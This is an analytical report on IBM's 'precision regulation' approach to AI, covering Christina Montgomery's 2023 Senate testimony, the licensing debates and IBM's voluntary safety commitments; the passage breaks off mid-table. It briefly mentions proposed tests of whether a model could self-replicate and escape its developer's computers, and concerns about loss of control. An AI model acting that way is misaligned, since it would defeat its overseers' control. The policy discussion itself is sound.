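# IBM's AI policy: Christina Montgomery and "precision regulation"

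## How IBM arrived at precision regulation, 2019 to 2022

Precision regulation is IBM's name for rules that apply to specific uses of artificial intelligence (AI) rather than to the technology itself, and that are stricter where the risk is greater. IBM first used the phrase for the regulation of illegal content on the internet. It proposed precision regulation for AI in January 2020 and has argued for it since. Christina Montgomery, its best-known advocate, did not write the original proposal, but she made the case for it to the US Senate in May 2023, when she was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

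IBM sells AI mainly to businesses and governments and has few consumer products. It said in its 2025 annual report that more than 80% of its revenue came from clients who buy across its software, consulting and infrastructure businesses. Software brought in about 45% of revenue, and IBM put its generative AI business at more than $12.5 billion since it began. The company was in a weaker position when it proposed precision regulation. Brody and Carville (2020) wrote in the Bloomberg report *The next frontier in tech policy* that IBM had staked its future on AI and cloud services after five straight quarters of shrinking sales.

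This business gives IBM a stake in whether rules apply to uses of AI or to the technology itself. When a bank uses IBM software to judge loan applications, the bank chooses the use and deals with the public, so a rule about lending applies first to the bank. A company with a consumer chatbot both builds the system and offers it to the public, for purposes that its users choose, so it would have the duties of both roles. A rule on the technology itself would apply directly to IBM, however ordinary its clients' uses. Rules on uses would still burden IBM, because the strictest would apply to clients such as banks, hospitals and public agencies, though IBM also offers tools for monitoring AI systems and could gain from the demand.

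In this debate, a developer builds an AI model, and a deployer puts it to use. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Under a licensing regime, a company needs government permission to build or release certain models. An open model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download; some developers also publish data sources and code. Federal preemption means a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

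### Montgomery, Padilla and the Policy Lab

Montgomery joined IBM as a lawyer in the mid-1990s. She became secretary to the board of directors in 2015 and chief privacy officer in 2019, according to Bryant's *IBM's CPO 'on the cutting edge' of technology in privacy*. The privacy job also involved getting an AI Ethics Board working, an internal body that reviews research projects and client work and sets company rules. Montgomery said the board considers whether IBM should deliver a system, as opposed to whether it could.

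Accounts differ on who founded that board. The National Association of Corporate Directors' biography *Christina Montgomery* credits Montgomery with creating it, while IBM's *Francesca Rossi* credits Rossi, the computer scientist who co-chaired it with Montgomery. According to IBM, the board received its mandate in 2019. The company has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board.

Another office, government and regulatory affairs, handled lobbying and public policy. In 2020 its head was Christopher Padilla, a former US under secretary for international trade. The Org's *Christina Montgomery*, an entry in an online directory, lists Montgomery as head of that office, but she held the post later and in an acting capacity. NACD's biography, written when she moved to General Motors in May 2025, says she "recently" served as acting vice president.

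Padilla's staff included Ryan Hagemann in Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc in Brussels, co-directors of the IBM Policy Lab, the company's forum for policy proposals. Hagemann had come from think tanks, where he worked on "soft law" (standards and guidance without the force of statute), and Leclerc from technology and music trade associations. The lab began quietly in November 2019, VentureBeat reported, and formally launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020.

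Hagemann was using the phrase "precision regulation" before the Lab existed. On 10 July 2019, IBM backed a change to Section 230, the US law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, as Nix reported in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield for Google, Facebook* (2019). Writing for IBM, Hagemann proposed that platforms should keep the shield only if they took "reasonable care" to curb unlawful uses of their services. The duty would fall on companies with the practical ability to remove material, not on every firm with a remote part in running the internet. This would have exempted most of what IBM does. BloombergQuint reported at the time, in *IBM Proposes Curbing Legal Protections for Internet Companies*, that the change would largely affect social media platforms and mean less for older technology companies. The reasoning may still be sound, but IBM's version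 of precision regulation put the burden on other firms from the start.

### The January 2020 paper

Hagemann and Leclerc applied the idea to AI in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which IBM published just before the Davos launch. They argued that no single set of rules could suit every industry that uses AI, and that companies had issued enough statements of principle. They instead proposed a framework with three pillars. Accountability should be proportionate to the application's risk and the organisation's role in it. Companies should be transparent about where they use AI, how they use it and why it reaches its conclusions. They should also test for bias and security before and after deployment.

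The framework divides responsibility between "providers", who contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, and "owners", who train, control, operate or own the models in commercial use. One company can be both. The distinction resembles the later one between developers and deployers, except that Hagemann and Leclerc count training as the owner's role. In 2020 a bank might well have trained its own model with a vendor's tools. A company that trains a large general model and rents out access to it does not fit either label neatly.

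Every provider and owner would begin with an initial risk assessment. It would weigh the potential for harm in the intended use, the degree of automation (including how far people take part), and whether the end user relies substantially on the system. The result would set the weight of five "policy imperatives":

1. Name a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and compliance.
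2. Apply different rules to different risks, with a detailed, auditable assessment for high-risk uses and a cursory one for some low-risk uses.
3. Disclose the purpose of the AI system to consumers and businesses, without having to reveal source code or trade secrets.
4. Explain how and why a system reached its conclusion, where that conclusion could significantly affect a person.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, before and after release.

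IBM already had an ethics board and a privacy chief to lead it, so the first imperative asked little of IBM itself.

The authors thought governments could get companies to test their AI systems well "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by relying on shared definitions and standards. Bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and CENELEC in Europe would convene the people to write them. Governments would help pay for testbeds, in which affected communities would take part. Companies that certified to recognised standards could receive a liability safe harbour, meaning some legal protection if their system later did harm. Existing anti-discrimination law would continue to apply to automated decisions.

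The framework therefore has few enforcement provisions. The company that wants to sell or use a system makes the first judgement of its risk, and Hagemann and Leclerc named no regulator to check that judgement, no list of high-risk uses and no penalties. IBM's press release, reprinted by MC Press Online as *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, went a little further. Its fifth imperative includes "co-regulation" for higher-risk uses, in which companies test and government carries out spot checks. The paper has no spot checks. The safe harbour also makes it harder for an injured person to recover damages from a certified company, a drawback that Hagemann and Leclerc did not discuss.

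Explaining the motive, Padilla told Brody and Carville that if companies refused regulation or waited, governments would probably react to some scandal with more prescriptive rules. Padilla added that meeting the standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville summed up the aim as rules stricter than industry would write alone and looser than governments might impose. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also called for AI regulation a day before, and the European Commission was drafting rules for "high-risk sectors". IBM had advised the EU's expert group on AI, and when the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the company supported the law's risk-based approach.

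### A credit score and a restaurant chatbot

Hagemann and Leclerc gave no worked examples, but two systems at opposite ends of the scale show how the parts fit together. In the first, a software vendor sells a machine-learning toolkit to a bank, which trains a model on its past loans and uses the scores to accept or refuse applicants. A wrong refusal can leave someone without a home, the decision is largely automatic, and the bank's staff rely heavily on the score. In the second, a vendor supplies a chatbot that a restaurant chain puts on its website to answer questions and take bookings. A wrong answer from the chatbot does much less harm, since the customer only loses a table.

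| Duty | Credit scoring: toolkit vendor (provider) | Credit scoring: bank (owner) | Chatbot: vendor and restaurant chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible official | Names one | Names one, who oversees the risk assessment | Each names one, perhaps as a small part of another job |
| Risk assessment | Initial, then detailed for lending uses | Initial, then detailed, with auditable records that it keeps for a minimum period | Initial; a cursory appraisal is enough |
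| Disclosure | Tells the bank what the toolkit is for | Tells applicants that it uses AI and for what purpose | Possibly none |
| Explanation | Makes it possible for a model to give reasons | Explains decisions, keeps audit trails of its data, provides error analysis | None, as a booking has no significant effect on a person |
| Testing | Tests before sale | Tests before use, monitors, retests, and obeys lending and anti-discrimination law | Basic checks |

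The testing row matters most for the bank. A model that is not given an applicant's race can still discriminate through postal codes, because past discrimination shaped where people live. The toolkit vendor cannot find that fault until the bank loads its own data, which is a good reason to place the heavier duty on the bank.

In the press release, IBM added that no one "should be tricked into interacting with AI", so the restaurant would presumably have to label its chatbot regardless of what the paper allows for low-risk systems.

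Small changes in the facts also move a system along the scale. Suppose a loan officer reviews each score and may overrule it. Automation and reliance both fall, at least on paper, and the bank has a reason to call its process human-led even if the officer nearly always accepts the machine's score. The assessment also starts from the intended use, but a vendor that rents the same general language model to the restaurant and the bank has no single intended use to assess. This problem was minor in 2020, when companies built most commercial systems for one task.

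### What the survey measured

IBM released the paper with a Morning Consult poll, *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020), in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation and fewer than 10% in either region preferred "broad regulation". Morning Consult surveyed 3,259 adults online between 8 and 13 January 2020 in the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. It reported margins of error of three points for the American results and two for the European results.

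The poll's sample is respectable, but the wording of its question limits what the result can show. Morning Consult asked about technology regulation in general, not AI. Respondents could say their view was closer to "an approach that carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" or to "an approach that bans the use of the entire technology", or that they did not know, as 31% of Americans did. The result shows that few people want to ban an entire technology, which hardly anyone in the AI debate was proposing. It cannot show that they prefer IBM's framework to a licensing regime, a new regulator or a general law on AI, because the poll did not offer those choices.

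More useful results from the same poll show that 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI in some form. Between 57% and 66% of Americans, and between 70% and 75% of Europeans, backed each of five proposals close to IBM's imperatives. The proposal for an ethics official was the least popular in both regions. The questions on these proposals left out costs, which tends to raise support for any proposal. Perhaps the best evidence for IBM's way of thinking is that people judged facial recognition differently depending on who was using it. Of the respondents, 59% trusted law enforcement agencies to use it responsibly, while 21% trusted advertisers to do so.

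### Facial recognition as the first application

Facial recognition was also the first AI technology for which IBM worked out detailed rules. In late 2019 Montgomery and Hagemann published IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, so Montgomery helped develop the approach before the general paper appeared. They distinguished three kinds of system. Face detection determines whether an image contains a face, without identifying anyone. Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. Facial matching, or "one-to-many" matching, compares a face with a database, as when police look for a suspect.

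Montgomery and Hagemann opposed blanket bans on facial recognition, which several American cities had adopted for their own agencies, because they thought the same rules should not apply to phones and police body cameras. They proposed that social media platforms obtain express consent before scanning users' photos, and that shops tell customers when a sign analyses their faces. They also wanted the United States to add facial recognition, especially one-to-many systems, to its export control list. They said police should publish regular reports on their use of the technology and have people check its results, and that it should never be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling.

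About seven months later, IBM left most of the facial recognition market. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to members of Congress that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (IBM, 2020). He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use the technology, and for audited bias tests of AI used in law enforcement. By raising the question of whether police should use facial recognition at all, Krishna conceded more than Montgomery and Hagemann had.

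IBM told Axios that it had reached the decision to leave facial recognition over several months, and that it would stop selling and updating the products but support existing clients as needed (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Pressure had been building for longer. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that systems from IBM and two other companies made more errors on women and people of colour than on white men. The business brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by SiliconANGLE (2020). IBM kept some related products, including facial authentication for devices, according to *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate* (2020), a Washington Post article reprinted by The Nation Thailand.

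The withdrawal does not fit easily with precision regulation. A company's choice of what to sell is not a law, and IBM did follow its own categories when it kept authentication. But it withdrew its "general purpose" product instead of relying on restrictions on the harmful ends to which customers could put it. In September 2020 IBM again asked for limits on a type of system. Shepardson reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) that Padilla had urged the Commerce Department to control exports of one-to-many technology to keep it from repressive governments.

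A British contract tested the commitment in 2023. Wilding's *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million deal with the Home Office for a national biometrics platform. The work would start with fingerprints and later add one-to-many face matching for immigration officials and police. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose, did not support mass surveillance and could not take in video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

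IBM has a case that the contract is consistent with the wording of Krishna's letter. The 2019 rules had also allowed police matching, provided there were published reports and human checks. But the contract contradicts the impression that IBM had given up such work, which the company did little to correct in 2020. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no one-to-many use of facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. If Mahmoudi is right, rules should prohibit one-to-many matching altogether rather than sort its uses by risk, since none of them would be acceptable.

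## The 2023 Senate hearing and the dispute over an AI agency and licences

Montgomery presented precision regulation to its largest audience on 16 May 2023, when she testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and several senators said they did not want to be as late in regulating AI as they had been with social media. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI methods. All three asked for regulation, and Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate for it (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). The witnesses disagreed about whether the rules should apply to AI models or to what people do with them.

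### Montgomery's proposals

In her written statement, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery compared AI to a wrench. A worker can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for desks and aeroplanes depend mainly on what each is for. She wanted Congress to treat AI in the same way, with four elements:

1. **Different rules for different risks.** A system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment should face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.
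2. **Defined risks.** Government should make clear which uses are inherently high-risk. The size of the possible harm and its likelihood are part of the test.
3. **Disclosure.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a person instead. Developers should disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on.
4. **Impact assessments.** For higher-risk uses, companies should test for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they have done so. Deployers of high-risk systems should keep monitoring and retesting them.

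The second element went further than the 2020 paper, which had no list of high-risk uses. Like the paper, Montgomery called for a lead ethics official. She also called for an ethics board and was open to a law requiring both.

The wrench comparison suits a simple tool that does only what its user makes it do. It fits aircraft engines less well. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies engines separately from the aircraft, because a fault in an engine design ends up in every aircraft that uses it. Much of the dispute at the hearing was about whether a large language model is more like a wrench or an engine.

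Montgomery also rejected a pause in development. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. She wrote that no pause was necessary because "these systems are within our control today". When Senator Josh Hawley suggested that a pause might help companies develop safety standards, she doubted that it was practical. This objection was stronger than her claim about control, since Marcus told the same hearing that even the makers of these systems do not entirely understand how they work. Marcus had signed the letter, but said his real concern was the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review. Altman preferred audits and safety tests to a fixed delay.

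### Altman, Marcus and the senators' questions

Altman wanted government to regulate the most capable models directly. A new agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away if the company did not meet safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, or "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" in the wording SecurityWeek reported. Independent experts would audit the results.

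Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models would need a licence. Altman answered that the easiest threshold to set would be based on the computing power that went into a model, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold would have lighter rules.

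Marcus proposed a cabinet-level organisation, arguing that AI creates too many risks, and changes too fast, for existing agencies to handle separately. His model was the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to show outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before releasing it widely, and the agency could recall it later. Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

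Montgomery's spoken answers on this point were less consistent than her statement. Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which no one may build without a licence, and asked whether the United States should have an agency to regulate AI. She replied, "I don't think so". Asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she answered "some of them potentially, yes" and returned to the need to define risks. She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not slow down action on present harms. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and many of the powers they would need.

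Booker later asked Montgomery whether she could imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency. "Oh, absolutely," she said. When he asked if Congress should work on one, she said Congress should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand emerging risks, and ended, "So, yes". The wording comes from Hendrix's rush transcript, which garbles some exchanges. The committee published its official record, *Oversight of A.I*, in 2024.

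Montgomery's answers are compatible if she meant that existing regulators should act first and that Congress might later add a body to watch for new risks. But she left open the possibility of an agency and some licences, and IBM soon ruled out both.

### "Every agency an AI agency"

The following week, Montgomery made her opposition to a new AI agency clear in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, an opinion article in The Hill. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that the Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and a new AI regulator would not, and that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration should likewise regulate self-driving cars. She added that a new agency would take years to create, face the same funding shortages as existing agencies and overlap with them.

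Under her plan, Congress would fund AI expertise at existing agencies and set up an AI Center of Competence in the General Services Administration or the White House science office. The centre would advise the agencies but have no regulatory power. She also wanted a national privacy or AI law that gave people rights over their data. It would entitle them to basic information about any AI that influenced an important decision about them, including how it was trained and its results in bias tests.

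This is a good plan for a train's braking system or a bank's lending model. It works less well for a single model that thousands of products depend on, because each agency would have authority over one use but not over the model itself. Several agencies might test the same model for the same fault, the kind of duplication Montgomery wanted to avoid. The Center of Competence could share their findings, but it could not order the developer to fix anything. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had said that Congress could create ten agencies, but if they didn't have enough money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around 'em". That problem affects both Montgomery's plan and a new agency.

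### Lawsuits and liability

Montgomery gave more detail on IBM's legal position on 5 June 2023, in her written *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. She asked for federal preemption of state laws that address similar concerns. She wanted agencies with technical expertise to enforce the new rules, with no private right of action, so individuals could not sue under the new law. Altman had called for a new liability framework, but Montgomery thought the common law, the rules courts have built up case by case, could deal with most questions. She did not want Section 230 to shield AI companies. She also asked for a way to find harms that existing regulators have no power to remedy, an admission that "every agency an AI agency" might leave gaps.

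Montgomery's opposition to private lawsuits is hard to reconcile with what she said at the hearing. Hawley had proposed a new federal right for people harmed by AI to sue the companies responsible. Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care Montgomery favoured would fit that idea, and she answered, "that's exactly right". She may have been agreeing only about the duty of care.

Under IBM's plan, a loan applicant who suffered discrimination could still sue under existing law, and Montgomery told the senators that a company cannot use AI as a shield against such a claim. But if a bank skipped its impact assessment, only an agency could act. Preemption could narrow people's options further, because most American injury law is state law and a broadly worded federal statute might displace it. Montgomery's confidence in the common law suggests that IBM did not intend this, but the statute would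 have to protect state injury claims.

### Krishna's case against licences

Neither Montgomery's written testimony nor her article in The Hill mentions licences. IBM's explicit opposition seems to date from after the hearing, when Krishna published an essay that newspapers reprinted, Inquirer Business under the title *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*. He proposed three tenets:

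- Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms.
- Make those who create and deploy AI accountable, not immune to liability.
- Support open AI innovation, not a licensing regime.

The second tenet applies to developers as well as deployers. For example, Krishna said that a programmer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. He accepted that such rules would expose IBM to legal risk. According to the news report *IBM CEO*, he thought this risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

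Krishna's first argument against licences is their cost. An applicant has to pay for lawyers and tests, and wait for months. A large company can spread the expense over millions of customers, while a start-up or a group of volunteers may give up. As small developers leave, the remaining companies gain market power. Krishna also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. This can happen because those companies employ most of the experts and have the strongest reason to lobby. Once they hold licences, they also have a reason to favour conditions that newcomers cannot meet.

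People with no stake in IBM shared this fear. Marcus supported licences, but told Welch that a badly designed regime could keep out "the little players" while achieving nothing. Hawley thought industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. Altman said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. OpenAI and IBM were both arguing for rules that suited them, since OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor, and IBM's clients gain from having many suppliers of cheap models.

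Krishna's comparison with semiconductors is less persuasive. He wrote that governments have never licensed the invention of chips and instead regulate when, where and how people use them. No one needs permission to design a chip, but since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export chips above certain performance levels to China. That threshold is based on capability, much as Altman's would be for AI models.

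The best argument for licences is that they take effect before any harm. A lawsuit comes afterwards and, as Marcus pointed out, can take a decade. It also deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, so a developer whose model could do more damage than the developer is worth does not bear the full cost of the risk. A licence would require the company to satisfy someone outside it first, and Graham argued that the threat of losing the licence would give the company a strong incentive to behave well.

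A licence is only useful if the tests it depends on are reliable, however, and in 2023 these were immature. Altman offered to send Ossoff a list of dangerous capabilities later, and Marcus said that scientists still lacked tools to detect misinformation reliably. A licence based on weak tests would give the leading companies official approval and put their rivals at a disadvantage. Krishna's argument is therefore strong against a licence for AI in general, but much weaker against one that applies only to the few companies training frontier models, because the small developers he wanted to protect would not need it. Krishna did not distinguish between the two, and IBM kept the tenet in its general form. An IBM official was still repeating it in April 2025, as the Daily Tribune (2025) reported from the Philippines.

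### Large risks outside the listed uses

Senator Mazie Hirono told Montgomery that a focus on uses would not be enough, because the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She did not see how rules on uses would distinguish the two. Senator Amy Klobuchar had already given an example in which her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long queues at a polling station in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address. OpenAI had not deployed ChatGPT as an election service, but the person who typed the request used it as one.

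Montgomery's own measure of risk makes this problem worse. If risk depends on the size and likelihood of a harm, the simplest way to score it is to multiply the two. This table uses invented figures to show how such a score works.

| Case (invented figures) | Harm if it happens | Chance in a year | Expected harm per year | On a list of high-risk uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant chatbot loses 1,000 bookings | $50,000 | Certain | $50,000 | No |
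| One bank's credit model wrongly refuses 2,000 people | $20 million | Certain | $20 million | Yes, as lending |
| General-purpose model helps a criminal to cause a disaster | $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | No, because no company offers it for this |

The general-purpose model scores five times as high as the credit model, although in almost every year it does no such harm. The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which no one can measure well. At 1 in 50,000 the two scores are equal, and at 1 in a million the general-purpose model scores only $1 million. A hundred banks with the same faulty credit model would also outscore the general-purpose model. But the objection requires only that some risks are large enough to deserve rules and do not belong to any use a company would declare, not that disasters matter more than lending.

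IBM replies that AI puts society at risk where it affects people. In her testimony, Montgomery cited IBM's *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models* (2023). A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many applications. She argued that a risk-based approach covers every application, including unforeseen ones, and holds those who cause harm accountable. She also argued that regulating AI "in a vacuum" would arbitrarily hold back innovation.

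This argument has some merit. A model does no harm until someone runs it, and Congress could add dangerous uses to its list as they came to light. But a criminal will not carry out an impact assessment, and listing a use that is already a crime adds little. The developer is much better placed to prevent the harm, by testing the model, removing dangerous material from its training data or holding back its release. In her written answers, Montgomery said that rules should target whoever is "best equipped to remediate problems". By that principle, some duties should fall on the developers of frontier models.

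IBM already accepts one rule on models themselves. Montgomery's third element would require a developer to disclose its training data and a model's performance, whatever its customers use the model for. This duty is much lighter than a licence. It could alert a regulator to a dangerous ability, but it would not give the regulator any power to stop the release. Still, IBM cannot ask for this rule and also reject every rule on the technology on principle, so its disagreement with Altman was over which duties on developers are worth the burden.

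### Power over frontier training in 2026

Some developers now want government to have more power than Altman proposed. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. It would also set a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and let government block risky training. Like Montgomery in 2023, Amodei rejects a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but he thinks developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

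The speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh reported in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also proposed domestic limits on when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability.

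Amodei's speed limit addresses the risk that a company could use a powerful model inside its own laboratory to design a successor. Regulators could easily miss this if they looked only at the point where AI reaches people, because no customer would be involved. Precision regulation could cover it, since building the next model is a specific use that Congress could put on a list. But a power to block training would stop a model before it had any use, so IBM could not support that power without giving up the central idea of precision regulation.

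IBM's position on government checks had softened by the time Amodei wrote. On 2 June 2026 Krishna welcomed President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026). The next day he told an Axios event that the arrangement was "voluntary, but like not quite voluntary", because the federal government could refuse to buy from companies that did not follow it (CEOInterviews, *Arvind Krishna on AI executive order*). A week later Amodei argued that the order should go further and require testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

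Krishna has also accepted government security reviews of AI models, provided that they take "a few days or a few weeks" and do not turn into a "bloated bureaucracy", as he told Fox Business in *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. Such a review examines the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of his first tenet. If the government could block a model's release, the review would in effect be a licence. Krishna prefers enforcement through federal purchasing, which is milder and puts more pressure on companies that sell to the government, as IBM does, than on developers without federal contracts.

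## Voluntary safety commitments, from the White House and Bletchley to Seoul

While Montgomery and Krishna argued against licences, IBM was making public promises about how it would build AI. There is no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, but outsiders can compare it with what the company does afterwards. Most of these promises concern AI models, although IBM was telling Congress to regulate how AI is used.

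### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. IBM joined in September with a second group of eight companies, among them Nvidia, Adobe and Cohere. The signatories promised to:

1. attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming"), using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
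3. protect proprietary and unreleased model weights from theft;
4. encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about the technology.

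The July commitments covered only models more powerful than anything the industry had released, which would have left IBM with almost nothing to do. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The commitments then applied whenever IBM improved on its best model, even if the new model was far behind OpenAI's. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

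Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They covered 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest.

IBM earned 16 of the 30 points, or 53.3%, which is about average. It ranked seventh, behind the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and ahead of everyone else in its September group. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Wang and colleagues report the mean as 53% in the abstract and 53.3% in the body of the version they posted online, and as 54% in the abstract of the conference proceedings version. The 16 scores they list average 52.5%, but the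 differences are too small to matter for IBM.

Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produce either. IBM, whose main models produced text, gained four points this way, which makes its score generous. Without the four labelling indicators, it would have 12 points out of 26, or 46%. It gained another point for belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety, which every company in the study had joined.

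The score is harsh on the security of model weights, for which IBM and ten other companies received 0%. Wang and colleagues counted only published evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. The commitment also suits IBM poorly because IBM lets anyone download the weights of its Granite models. Those weights still need protection before release, when a thief could obtain a model that IBM had not finished testing. The paper's average for this commitment is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body, and the lower figure fits the company scores.

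IBM's public documents also did not earn the point for showing that it had a trust and safety team with adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. IBM might have expected to do well here, since it had been urging other companies since 2020 to put someone in charge of AI ethics, although a trust and safety team deals with misuse of a company's products and is not the same as an ethics board.

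### IBM at Bletchley Park

The British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes IBM among 40 companies and industry bodies but does not name their representatives. Attending did not commit IBM to anything.

On the opening day, Nicola Hodson, IBM's chief executive for the UK and Ireland, set out the company's requests in *Now is the time for global collaboration on AI* (Hodson, 2023). She repeated Montgomery's requests for rules on high-risk uses and for disclosure, and also asked governments to consult widely and support an open AI ecosystem. She mentioned longer-term risks, but none of her requests dealt with a model that could be dangerous before it reached the public.

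Hodson's objection to licences differed from Krishna's. She warned against "broad exemptions from liability through licensing regimes", presumably because a licensed company could argue in court that the government had approved its product. The concern is reasonable, but legislators can require a licence and leave liability intact, as they do with driving licences. The safe harbour in IBM's own 2020 paper has the same drawback of limiting companies' liability.

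### The promise at Seoul

IBM made a more demanding promise on 21 May 2024, when it and 15 other organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless reduced. The company chooses its own thresholds, with input from trusted parties such as its home government, and explains how it chose them.

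One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the Seoul commitments, a company with that threshold would test how close its model came to it. If the model reached the threshold, the company would follow a procedure written in advance, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could bring the risk below the threshold.

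The companies also agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A day after making these commitments, IBM signed a separate business pledge to work with AI safety institutes and help identify AI-generated content, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*.

The Seoul thresholds limit what a model may be able to do, whatever its intended use, so IBM voluntarily accepted the kind of rule it did not want in law. A company can consistently do both if it thinks developers understand their own models better than an agency would. But the argument for leaving the matter to developers depends on their record of keeping such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, welcomed the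 commitments but said governments would have to add regulation.

### What IBM published

IBM responded three days before the deadline with *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), subtitled "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework". The document noted that IBM had signed the commitments at Seoul and said the company's practices aligned with their "core objectives". Much of it describes governance that already existed, including IBM's ethics principles and an internal programme for tracking models and data.

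IBM also summarised a guide to its Granite models from October 2024. The guide has four steps: prepare the data, train and align the model, evaluate it and screen it for vulnerabilities, then use feedback to improve it. The rest of the document mostly lists partnerships and open-source tools, such as models that detect risky prompts and responses. The table compares the document with the eight numbered commitments from Seoul.

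| Seoul commitment | IBM's document of 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Partly: evaluation and screening of Granite, with no mention of severe risks such as biological weapons |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nothing |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | General safeguards, but no thresholds to measure them against |
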